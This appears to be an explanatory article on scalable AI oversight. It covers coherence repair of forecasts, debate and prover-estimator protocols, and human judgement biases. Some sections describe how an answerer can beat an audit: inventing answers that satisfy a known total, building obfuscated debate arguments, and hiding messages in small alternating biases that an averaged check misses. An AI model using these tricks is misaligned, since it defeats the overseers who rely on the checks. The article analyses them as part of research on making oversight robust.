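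| Cold and dry | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0.23 |

Every incoherent forecast can be repaired into a coherent one that scores better under every outcome. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) traces this result for squared error to the statistician Bruno de Finetti (1974). Conversely, no other forecast scores at least as well as a coherent one under every outcome.

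The proof for squared error is mostly geometry. Let q be the stated forecast, p the nearest coherent one, and v the row of zeros and ones for whatever actually happens. The row v is itself a coherent point, since it is one of the corners. The coherent set also has no dents, so the straight line from p to v stays inside it. Now consider the angle at p between the line to q and the line to v. If it were less than 90 degrees, a small step from p towards v would bring us closer to q, and p would not be the nearest coherent point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

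(distance from v to q)² ≥ (distance from v to p)² + (distance from p to q)²

The left side is the total squared error of the stated forecast, and the first term on the right is the total squared error of the repaired forecast. The repair therefore lowers the total squared error by at least the squared distance it moves the answers. In the weather example, it moves three answers by 0.1 each, which guarantees an improvement of at least 0.03.

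Predd and colleagues extend the theorem to every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Under squared error, which is proper, someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.2425 for saying 65%. Absolute error isn't proper, because saying 65% would lower that person's expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. For other proper rules, the proof replaces squared distance with the extra penalty expected under that rule for stating q when the true probability is p.

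The guarantee applies only when the distance used for the repair matches the rule used for scoring. The weather repair increases total absolute error in three of the four outcomes. Even with proper scoring rules, a repair can improve the score under one rule and worsen it under another. Suppose a model gives three candidates chances of 90%, 2% and 2%, and one of them must win. The least-squares repair gives 92%, 4% and 4%. If the favourite wins, total squared error falls from 0.0108 to 0.0096, but the logarithmic score gets worse, rising from 0.146 to 0.165. The logarithmic score adds up −ln of the probability that the model gave to the correct side of each question.

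### How a repair can spoil correct answers

The theorem concerns the total over all the questions, and individual answers can get worse. In the earlier transport example, the four shares must total 100 but add up to 110, so the least-squares repair subtracts 2.5 from each, including any that were already correct.

| | Bus | Train | Car | On foot | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | |
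| Answer | 30 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 250 |
| Repaired | 27.5 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 225 |

The repair improves the bus and train figures but worsens the car and walking figures, from 5 too low to 7.5 too low. Total squared error still falls by 25.

The residual fixes the size of that improvement. When n answers have one known total and the repair moves them equally, total squared error falls by exactly the squared residual divided by n, which here is 100/4 = 25. It falls by the same 25 wherever the errors are:

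| Errors in the four answers | Squared error before | Squared error after | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.5, +2.5, +2.5, +2.5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| +10, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 75 | 3 |
| +10, +10, −5, −5 | 250 | 225 | 2 |

The residual is 10 in all three cases, so the auditor can't tell whether the repair has removed the whole error or made three correct answers wrong. When the errors cancel completely, the repair changes nothing. Spreading the 18 missing violations over 988 unflagged transcripts helped so little because, by the formula, it lowered the total squared error by only 18²/988, or about 0.33.

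In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%, so it can't be more likely. The nearest coherent answer is 0.45 for both. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, this repair improves both answers. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, it reduces total squared error from 0.04 to 0.025 but makes the first answer, which was exactly right, too high by 0.05.

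The repair lowers the two answers' total squared error against the true probabilities by at least 0.005, whatever those probabilities are. The true probabilities must be coherent, so the geometric argument applies to them just as it does to outcomes. Yuan and colleagues conclude that whether the repair is an improvement depends entirely on the unknown truth, but that is correct only for each answer taken separately.

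Their criticism matters most when someone cares about one question more than the others. In their own tests, they grouped each forecasting question with related ones, repaired the probabilities for the whole group, and scored only the original questions. The theorem guarantees nothing about that score. Least-squares repair lowered it by 2.8%, but the researchers wanted a larger reduction, so they trained a model to also consider the reasoning behind each forecast.

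### Many judges who each answer some questions

Ordinary averaging across a panel works well when every judge is coherent and answers every question, but *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* points out that real experts are often incoherent and skip questions. Skipping is normal in decomposed oversight, where each model or person answers only some of the subquestions.

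The coherent approximation principle, which Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, proposed, extends the least-squares repair to this situation. It pools all the judges' answers and looks for one coherent set of probabilities that is as close as possible to all of them. If qᵢⱼ is the probability that judge i gives to event j, the principle chooses the coherent probabilities pⱼ that minimise

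Σ (pⱼ − qᵢⱼ)²

where the sum includes only the questions that each judge answered. When coherent judges all answer the same questions, the result is their ordinary average.

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, show why the average fails otherwise. In their example, three judges each answer two of three questions:

| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | Repaired |
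|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | 75% | 60% | | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| B happens | 20% | | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Both happen | | 40% | 0% | 20% | 15% |

Each judge is coherent, but their average is not, because it makes "both" twice as likely as B. The principle moves these two figures to 15% and leaves the first figure unchanged, as the last column shows.

The guarantee now applies to the whole panel's answers taken together, and an individual judge's error may increase. For example, if one judge gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, the principle replaces both answers with 50%. If the event happens, the total squared error falls from 0.82 to 0.50, but the first judge's squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.25.

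Exact repair quickly becomes impractical as the number of events grows. A set of n basic yes-or-no events can have 2ⁿ elementary outcomes, which is about a thousand for ten events and more than a billion for 30. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Even checking whether a set of answers is coherent can be this hard.

Predd and colleagues therefore enforce coherence in small groups. One group might contain an event and its opposite, and another might contain "A", "B" and "A and B". The algorithm repairs one group at a time by least squares, leaving the other answers alone, and uses the updated answers when it repairs the next group. Repairing one group can make another incoherent, so it goes through the whole list repeatedly. In tests on five sets of forecasts, it settled within ten passes. On the largest set, which had 1,598 distinct events built from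 30 basic ones, it took about ten seconds, compared with several hours for the earlier method. It lost little accuracy. When it repaired each judge's answers in that set separately, the average Brier score was 0.273, against 0.272 for an exact solution.

Each pass leaves the total squared error the same or lower under every possible outcome, because the theorem applies to every group. But the answers can remain incoherent as a whole. Suppose three candidates for one post each have a 50% chance of winning, and no two can both win. Every pair is coherent, so an auditor who checked only pairs would find no residual, yet the three chances add up to 150%. The algorithm can also end at a set of answers that is coherent within every group but is not the nearest such set to the original answers.

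### Choices that decide which answers move

A residual does not determine which answers should change. That depends on the distance, weights and set of questions the auditor chooses.

Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, shows how much the distance matters. An expert gives a 50% chance that the next flu pandemic will come in a particular year and a 10% chance that it won't. Three reasonable distances lead to three repairs:

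| Repair | Will | Won't |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance: add the same amount to each answer | 70% | 30% |
| Binary Kullback–Leibler divergence: multiply each answer's odds by the same factor | 75% | 25% |
| Generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence: multiply each answer by the same factor | 83% | 17% |

Kullback–Leibler divergence, from information theory, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Its binary version matches the logarithmic score. In the transport example, multiplying each share by the same factor would cut the total squared error to about 212 instead of 225, but only because the two overestimates happened to be the larger figures.

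The result can also depend on whether we repair the experts' answers before or after averaging them. Pettigrew adds a second expert, who gives 20% and 60%. If we scale each expert's answers to total 100% and then average them, the chance of a pandemic is 54%. If we average first and then scale, it is 50%. If we repair the answers by minimizing squared distance instead, the order makes no difference.

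The auditor multiplies each squared change by a weight, giving more trusted answers higher weights so that the repair moves them less. Hess and Levine justify this for judges who each observe a known number of independent trials and report how often the event occurred. The best weights are then the numbers of trials. AI overseers rarely have such counts. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* instead estimates each judge's credibility, which improved accuracy for a panel of about 16,000 people forecasting the 2008 US presidential election.

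A repair with poor weights can make the figures less accurate. In the transport example, if the auditor gives the car and walking figures four times the weight of the other two, the repair takes 4 points each from bus and train and 1 each from car and walking, and the total squared error falls from 250 to 144. If the auditor gives the extra weight to bus and train instead, the repaired shares are 29, 29, 21 and 21, and the total squared error rises to 324. The theorem still holds, because it now guarantees an improvement only in the weighted total, which counts the squared errors for bus and train four times and falls from 850 to 810.

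An auditor can create the same distortion without choosing any weights. Predd and colleagues show that several answers to one question have the same effect as one answer equal to their average and weighted by their number. Suppose four copies of a model estimate the bus share and four the train share, while only one copy estimates each of the others. If the bus and train estimates share a bias and are all 30, the repair again gives 29, 29, 21 and 21. The repeated mistake gets more weight, so most of the correction falls on the questions that fewer copies answered.

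The usual statistical argument for least squares also fails when copies of one model share a bias, because it assumes that independent, normally distributed noise of equal size has distorted every answer. Under that assumption, the coherent approximation is the most likely set of true probabilities.

An extra question can change the result even when it adds no information. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) considers three events, exactly one of which must happen. Amira gives them 30%, 60% and 10%. Benito gives the first two 20% and 60% and doesn't mention the third, although his answers imply 20% for it. The coherent approximation principle combines their answers into 26.25%, 61.25% and 12.5%. If Benito states the 20%, the result is 25%, 60% and 15%. Amira has more influence in the first case only because she answered more questions. Dividing each judge's contribution by the number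 of questions answered reduces the difference but doesn't remove it.

Hess and Levine call the missing property content invariance, meaning that two sets of answers with the same information should have the same effect. An overseer who breaks one part of a problem into many subquestions and another part into only a few may therefore change the repaired answers without learning anything new.

### Recording the residual before the repair

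Jones (2011) notes in *Coherent Approximation of Distributed Expert Assessments* that inconsistency with a known structure is a common sign of expert error. Repair removes that sign, because the residual is zero after an exact repair however wrong the original answers were. For example, transport shares of 40, 40, 35 and 35 total 150, but subtracting 12.5 from each gives 27.5, 27.5, 22.5 and 22.5, which total 100 and match the repaired list from the original answers.

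If the system repairs each batch before anyone looks at it, the auditor sees 25 correct totals and also loses the evidence of bias that averaging the residuals over the 25 batches would have given.

Repaired answers also distort later checks on the answerers. Suppose someone verifies all four transport shares and finds that the original bus and train estimates were each 10 points off, while the other two were each 5 points off. After the repair, every figure is 7.5 points off, so the four copies look equally inaccurate. An auditor can avoid this by storing each answerer's original figures and the constraints before combining or repairing anything.

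## Proofs about answerers who try to pass the check

The errors discussed so far were unintentional, but to pass an audit, a model with access to the constraint can choose answers that satisfy it. If the four transport shares must total 100, the model can invent three of them and subtract their sum from 100 to get the fourth. The residual is then always zero, no matter how many batches the auditor averages.

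Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, have protocols for this situation. A powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a verifier with much less computing power questions the prover about it. The verifier picks each question at random after the prover has committed to its earlier answers, so the prover can't prepare for it.

### How random questions expose a false total

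The sum-check protocol tests a claim about the sum of a function over many inputs. For example, let

g(x, y) = 1 + x + 2xy

where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 1, 1, 2 and 4, so the correct total is 8. A verifier could add these up without help, but a function of 30 such variables has more than a billion values, and sum-check needs only 30 rounds. Both parties calculate in a large prime field, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. The numbers in this example are too small for that to matter.

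In the first message, the prover sums g over both values of y and keeps x as a variable, which gives 4X + 2. In the second, the prover replaces x with a number the verifier chose at random and keeps y as a variable. The table compares an honest prover with one who claims a total of 9.

| Step | Honest prover | Dishonest prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 8 | 9 |
| First message | 4X + 2 | 5X + 2 |
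| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| Verifier draws X = 5 | 22 | 27 |
| Second message | 6 + 10Y | 6 + 15Y |
| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 6 + 16 = 22 | 6 + 21 = 27 |
| Verifier draws Y = 3 | 36 | 51 |
| Verifier computes g(5, 3) | 36 | 36 |

The dishonest prover passes both consistency checks, since it is easy to write a message that adds up to the previous figure. The verifier catches the lie only when it computes g(5, 3) directly and gets 36 instead of 51. Without that step, the prover could get the verifier to accept any total. The consistency checks still help because they force a prover who starts with a false total to keep giving false figures until the verifier reaches one it can check with little computation.

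The dishonest prover could pass only by luck. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so a false message gives the right value for at most one of the numbers the verifier might draw. In the table, 5X + 2 and 4X + 2 agree only at X = 0. If the verifier had drawn 0, the prover could have told the truth from then on and passed. With a prime near a billion, the chance of a lucky draw in at least one of the two rounds is about two in a billion.

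The prover must also send each message before learning the random number. A prover who knew that the verifier would draw 5 could claim a total of 17 and send 3X + 7. The polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 17, and its value at 5 is 22, which is correct, so the prover could answer every later question honestly.

### Why human judgement needs a different method

The verifier in the example could evaluate g at x = 5, although the original question only concerned 0 and 1, because g is a formula. This doesn't work for human judgement. If x determines which of two studies a reviewer should assess, x = 5 doesn't correspond to any study.

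In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain that classical interactive proofs assume a complete mathematical description of the computation. Their paper treats human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. If a conclusion depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all, and no single-prover protocol can avoid this for every computation.

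Chen and colleagues find two cases where a verifier can do much better. In the first, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change. Suppose a conclusion depends on 10,000 judgements and would stay the same if 5% of them were wrong. A prover would have to misreport more than 500 to support a false conclusion, and a random sample of 100 would include at least one of those more than 99% of the time. In the second, the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula simple enough for methods like sum-check, so the verifier needs only one query. A database can be converted into this form, but nobody has such a formula for human judgement.

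### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In debate, a second model looks for the flaw, so the judge doesn't need a formula. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit of about a million logic gates can answer a yes-or-no question, the judge can settle it by reading just 23 bits of the debate. But this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw.

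Real debaters may not be able to tell which step of an argument is wrong, even when both know that its conclusion is false. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether a large number is prime. A computer can quickly show that a number is composite without finding its factors. For example, if n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves 4, so 15 isn't prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 3 and 5. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and works on numbers with hundreds of digits. Factoring such a number can be far beyond any known method.

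Suppose a dishonest debater says that a product of two huge primes is prime. The debater splits the range of possible factors into 1,000 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The fast test proves that at least one of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which. An opponent who picks an interval at random will probably pick one with no factor. If the opponent picks one that does contain a factor, the dishonest debater can split it into 1,000 smaller intervals, and so on. Testing the answer to the whole question therefore reveals an error that is hard to find by examining the answers to the parts.

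This also happened in debates between people. In 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and other researchers had people debate physics problems in front of human judges. They found rules that dealt with several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous terms, but none for obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they studied. They couldn't just reject long arguments that would fail if a single step were wrong, because honest arguments often looked the same. However, they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws.

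They also sketched a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false because a true statement can't imply a false one, and if A is false, the first is false. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way with a new uncertain statement. After ten levels there are 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

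*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) avoids the problem by using protocols in which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. But the debaters must write out the entire argument in steps a person could judge. For a large code change, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

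### Paying for inconsistencies between levels

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised in July 2026, doesn't require anyone to find the false step. One model, the prover, answers the question and splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely things are to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
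2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and then lists subclaims and a rule for combining them.
3. The estimator gives a joint distribution over the subclaims, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false.
4. The protocol draws one combination from this distribution and applies the rule, which gives 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's payment depends on the difference between this result and the estimator's earlier probability. It is positive if the prover predicted the direction correctly and negative if not, and the estimator's payment is the exact opposite.
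5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the new claim, and the process repeats. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

On average, the difference in step 4 is the residual between a parent answer and its parts. Suppose the estimator first gives a claim a 90% chance and then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 50%. A prover who said "too high" earns, on average, 0.4 times the stake for that round.

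The estimator must give a joint distribution because the subclaims' separate probabilities don't determine the parent claim's probability. If two subclaims each have a 50% chance, the chance that both are true could be anything from 0% to 50%.

An estimator can always avoid a residual by choosing subclaim probabilities that fit its earlier answer. As in sum-check, this only passes the error down one level at a time until a human judges a claim directly.

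### Stable and unstable arguments

The protocol works well only for arguments that small errors can't overturn. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρε. This must hold however the errors are related.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies support the drug, and the claim is that more than half do. At least ten of those 40, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If each supporting study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong.

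| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Combinations in the joint distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of 60 studies must support the drug, and 40 do | 10 of the 40 | 4 | about 10¹⁸ |
| More than half of 60 studies must support the drug, and 31 do | 1 of the 31 | 31 | about 10¹⁸ |
| All ten steps of a proof must be correct, and they are | 1 of the 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Two of three tests must pass, and all three do | 2 of the 3 | 1.5 | 8 |

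An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. This definition caused an error in the main theorem, which three authors who joined later found and fixed. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, meaning each subclaim's overall chance of being true.

Shared errors can make a large difference in the drug example. If each of the 40 supporting studies independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that ten or more are wrong is about 1 in 50,000. But suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared cause makes a random ten of them wrong. Each study still has a 5% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion fails 20% of the time. A limit on the conditional probabilities would exclude this case, because finding one faulty study raises the probability that the others are wrong.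 The corrected definition includes it, and so allows for shared bias.

### What the protocol guarantees

By the completeness theorem, an honest prover can win. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is ρ-stable, the prover can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ in a debate with d levels of subclaims, however powerful the estimator is.

To see why, suppose ρ is 4 and there is one level of subclaims. The stake is 1/16 for the opening answer, 1/4 for the subclaims and 1 for the human judgement. The prover makes a true claim, and the estimator dishonestly gives it a 20% chance. This saves the estimator 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05 on the opening payment. The estimator then has two main options:

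- It can give honest probabilities for the subclaims. These imply 100% for the claim, so the residual is 0.8 and costs the estimator 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2.
- It can give subclaim probabilities that still imply 20%. The conclusion is then off by 0.8, so stability means that at least one subclaim is off by at least 0.8/4 = 0.2. The prover picks that subclaim, and the human judgement costs the estimator at least 0.2.

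Either way, the estimator loses at least 0.2 to save 0.05. Mixing the two options doesn't help, because each round's stake is ρ times the previous one. This factor exactly offsets the most an error can shrink from one level to the next under the stability condition.

The soundness theorem covers dishonest provers. For any prover strategy, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payment below

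(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

Suppose the prover splits the possible factors of a composite number into ten intervals, exactly one of which contains a factor, and neither side can do better than guess which. The estimator gives each interval a 90% chance of being factor-free, and gives zero probability to all ten being factor-free. The residual is zero because the estimator also gives zero probability to the number being prime. If the prover picks an interval and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so its average gain is zero even though the estimator doesn't know where the factor is.

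Together, the theorems let an auditor judge the prover without an answer key. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a prover who is always right can earn at least 1/256 on average, while a good estimator limits a prover who is right half the time to about 1/512. If training reaches the equilibrium the theory describes, and the conditions hold on nearly all questions, the prover answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of questions correctly. More computation can make ε small.

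These are averages over many questions, so the protocol can still reward a wrong answer to a particular question. The proof also only shows that a good estimator exists. It builds one by repeatedly finding a way the prover could tell the estimates from the truth and then adjusting the estimates. Nobody can run this procedure on hard questions, since it needs the correct answers. In practice, training would have to find the estimator some other way.

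To be sound, the protocol has to reject unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. The clearest example is a mathematical proof in which every step must hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check such proofs and reserving debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

### What the guarantee costs

The size of the estimator in the proof grows in proportion to

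q × 2³ᑫ × n × d² / η²

where q is the number of subclaims at each level and n is the length of the question. The exponential term comes from the 2ᑫ combinations in the joint distribution. Going from three subclaims to ten multiplies the cost by about seven million. This makes the example of 60 studies impractical for the protocol as it stands, although the argument is stable. A prover would need to group the studies into a few subclaims and argue for each group separately.

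Depth also increases the number of debates needed for training, because the honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks by a factor of ρ with each level. At depth d, trainers need on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. If every step has to hold, ρ equals q, and training this way is no better than checking all qᵈ claims at the bottom.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the joint distribution. The prover states which subclaims are true, and these answers must combine to give the answer to the parent claim. The opponent then works out how many errors would overturn the conclusion. If the argument is too sensitive to errors, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges the last one.

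For example, suppose a prover falsely claims that 40 of the 60 studies support the drug, when at most 30 do. The prover is lying about at least ten of those 40, so checking one at random finds a lie at least a quarter of the time. With three levels like this, one debate exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1/64. An honest prover always wins, so a single loss justifies rejecting the claim, and about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching a lie. If ρ were 31, as in the close vote, the same chance would require about 89,000 debates.

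This protocol also has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works on each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better for a given argument if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for judgements, because it needs on the order of ρᵈ of them even with an honest opponent helping the judge. Sum-check avoids this limit because it uses the formula for g. Li and colleagues note that doing the same with human judgement would in effect require reading the code that implements it, which they consider implausible.

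### Objections and replies

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented an earlier version of the protocol to other researchers, who raised several objections before the definition of stability was corrected.

Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look the same, and she didn't think the protocol did this for her original examples. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, replied that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should still find the result significant. The proofs support both views, since they rule out rewards for systematic lying but guarantee a win only for honest arguments that are stable.

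How often honest arguments are stable is an empirical question. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that enough independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, but a judge needs some reason to believe the pieces are independent. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on separate lines of evidence. She also thought it plausible that her recipe for obfuscating any claim wouldn't always work.

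Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models with access to the same knowledge. If the prover is much stronger, it may be able to hide flaws from the estimator, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Charlie Steiner asked about human judges with a systematic bias, such as rating every claim with a negative tone as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could word them to exploit this bias. The estimator would then lose money whether it disagreed with the judge or copied the judge's inconsistent views. Irving agreed this was a big issue. Debate is a quick way to find out what people would conclude if they judged every step, so if their judgements are consistently biased, debate will reach the same wrong answer they would. He thought better protocols might withstand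 some kinds of systematic error.

It is also unclear whether models can learn to play the game. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with one to eight billion parameters as provers and estimators on reading-comprehension questions. The estimators' Brier scores fluctuated without improving consistently, and the provers' rewards stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted from the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%. Guan and Hou see a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training teaches, but they don't regard their results as refuting the theory. Their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments.

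### Leaning one way without changing the verdict

A prover can have aims besides winning. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The prover can argue correctly that it is, while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also comes to believe the claim about maintenance, which nobody debated.

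They analyse this in a version of the 2024 doubly-efficient protocol, in which the prover reports a probability at each step of a computation. An opponent can challenge a report, but the verifier overturns it only if it is off by more than a set tolerance. A prover can therefore shift each report slightly up to signal one thing or slightly down to signal another. Each shift is too small to be overturned and barely affects who wins, but over many rounds the shifts can reveal a good deal.

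To counter this, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average signed error over a window of recent rounds. As with residuals averaged over batches, the smallest bias the verifier can detect falls with the square root of the number of rounds, so a window of 100 rounds can expose a bias one-tenth the size of what a single round can. In their analysis, an honest prover with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a prover whose reports are biased by more than the detectable amount wins less than 1% of the time.

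Unlike the residual of a known total, this average requires comparing the prover's reports with human judgement or another trusted source, so a longer window means more work for the verifier. The average also detects only a bias that persists in one direction. A prover could encode the message by shifting the reports up in half of the rounds and down in the other half, and the average error would be zero.

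## Experiments with human judges

People who answer subquestions honestly still make errors, and splitting the question can cause some of these errors. When people judge the parts of an event separately, the probabilities they give usually add up to more than the probability they give the whole event. A consistency constraint can expose this bias even when the correct answers are unknown, and several experiments have measured how much repairing the answers to satisfy such constraints improves their accuracy.

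### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. For example, "an accident" and "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same causes of death, but people usually judge the longer description to be more likely. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect.

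In the theory, each description has some amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. Its judged probability is its share of the total support:

judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose a server crash has four possible causes, and each has a support of 3 when someone names it. A person who judges one cause compares it with "some other cause". That phrase is vague, so it gets a support of only 6, although the three causes it covers would get 9 if the question named them. The person therefore gives the named cause a probability of 3/(3 + 6), or 33%. If other people judge the other three causes the same way, the four answers total 133%.

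The two psychologists also tested whether people just take the mention of an option as a hint that it is likely. They asked each person to estimate what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of that person's telephone number. The digit was plainly arbitrary, but the estimates for all the digits still added up to more than 100%. This resembles decomposed oversight because each person judged only one part.

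The formula also implies that the probabilities a person gives to the two answers to a yes-or-no question add up to 100%. In the server example, the person who gives one cause 33% gives "some other cause" 67%.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found both patterns among 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts read about a fictional region with four tribes, two friendly and two hostile, and judged which tribe a detained person belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which traits the detainee had. Half used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard intelligence method in which analysts rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. The table shows the average totals, which should all be 100%.

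| Probabilities added | Analysts free to choose a method | Analysts using the standard method |
|---|---|---|
| The four tribes | 154% | 177% |
| Friendly and hostile | 98% | 95% |

The difference between the two groups of analysts could be due to chance, but the excess in the first row is far too large to be explained that way. An auditor who asked only whether the detainee was friendly or hostile would have found almost no residual.

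Splitting an event into just two parts can greatly increase its total judged probability. In earlier experiments that Mandel and colleagues cite, students judged the chance of terrorism by Al Qaeda and the chance of terrorism by anyone else. The two figures added up to 2.4 times the chance the students gave to terrorism as a whole.

The probabilities people give for "yes" and "no" on the same question don't always add up to 100% either. Idson, Krantz and colleagues report totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. In another study, intelligence analysts' totals fell significantly short of 100%, and training in probabilistic reasoning reduced the shortfall.

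The unpacking effect violates additivity, the constraint that the probabilities of the parts must add up to the probability of the whole, or to 100% if the parts cover every possibility. An auditor who splits a question into many parts should expect the total to be too high even when the judges are careful, so an excess alone is not a sign of bad faith.

### The pull towards equal shares

Another bias doesn't change the total probability. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, show that people are biased towards assigning equal probabilities to whichever events a question lists. They suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

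*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* illustrates this with the question of whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. Someone who thinks of two possibilities, "hottest" and "not hottest", starts from a probability of 1/2, while someone who compares Sunday with each of the other six days starts from 1/7. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the effect remains when people can give a range instead of a single figure.

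In an invented example, the evidence supports a 70% chance that a software fault caused the server crash and a 30% chance that a hardware fault did. One group of judges sees these two options, and another sees four, with hardware faults divided into disk, power supply and network card. Both groups give probabilities halfway between an equal split across the options they see and what the evidence supports.

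| | Supported by the evidence | Two options listed | Four options listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | 70% | 60% | 47.5% |
| All hardware faults | 30% | 40% | 52.5% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neither list has a residual, so coherentization would leave both unchanged. The chance of a software fault can't depend on how the question divides the hardware faults, and this constraint exposes the bias. An auditor can apply it by giving different lists to different groups and comparing their answers.

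The comparison shows that at least one list has distorted the answers, but it doesn't show which one. If the evidence had supported 25% for a software fault, the judges with four options would have been right, and those with two would have said 37.5%.

An auditor who assumes that the pull is equally strong in both groups can also correct the answers. Moving from two options to four lowers the equal share from 50% to 25%, and the software figure falls by half as much, from 60% to 47.5%. The equal share must therefore make up half of each answer. Since 60% is halfway between 50% and 70%, the evidence must support 70%. This correction depends on the assumption, which the auditor can test by giving a third group a list of a different length.

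### How much repair improves people's answers

The earlier theorem guarantees that least-squares repair lowers the total squared error of incoherent answers, but only experiments can measure how incoherent people's answers are and how much repair reduces their error.

In the weather study by Osherson and colleagues, college students estimated the chances of simple weather events and combinations of them. No student's estimates were coherent, but each student's were close to a coherent set of probabilities. Replacing the original estimates with these coherent ones reliably improved accuracy, as measured by squared error.

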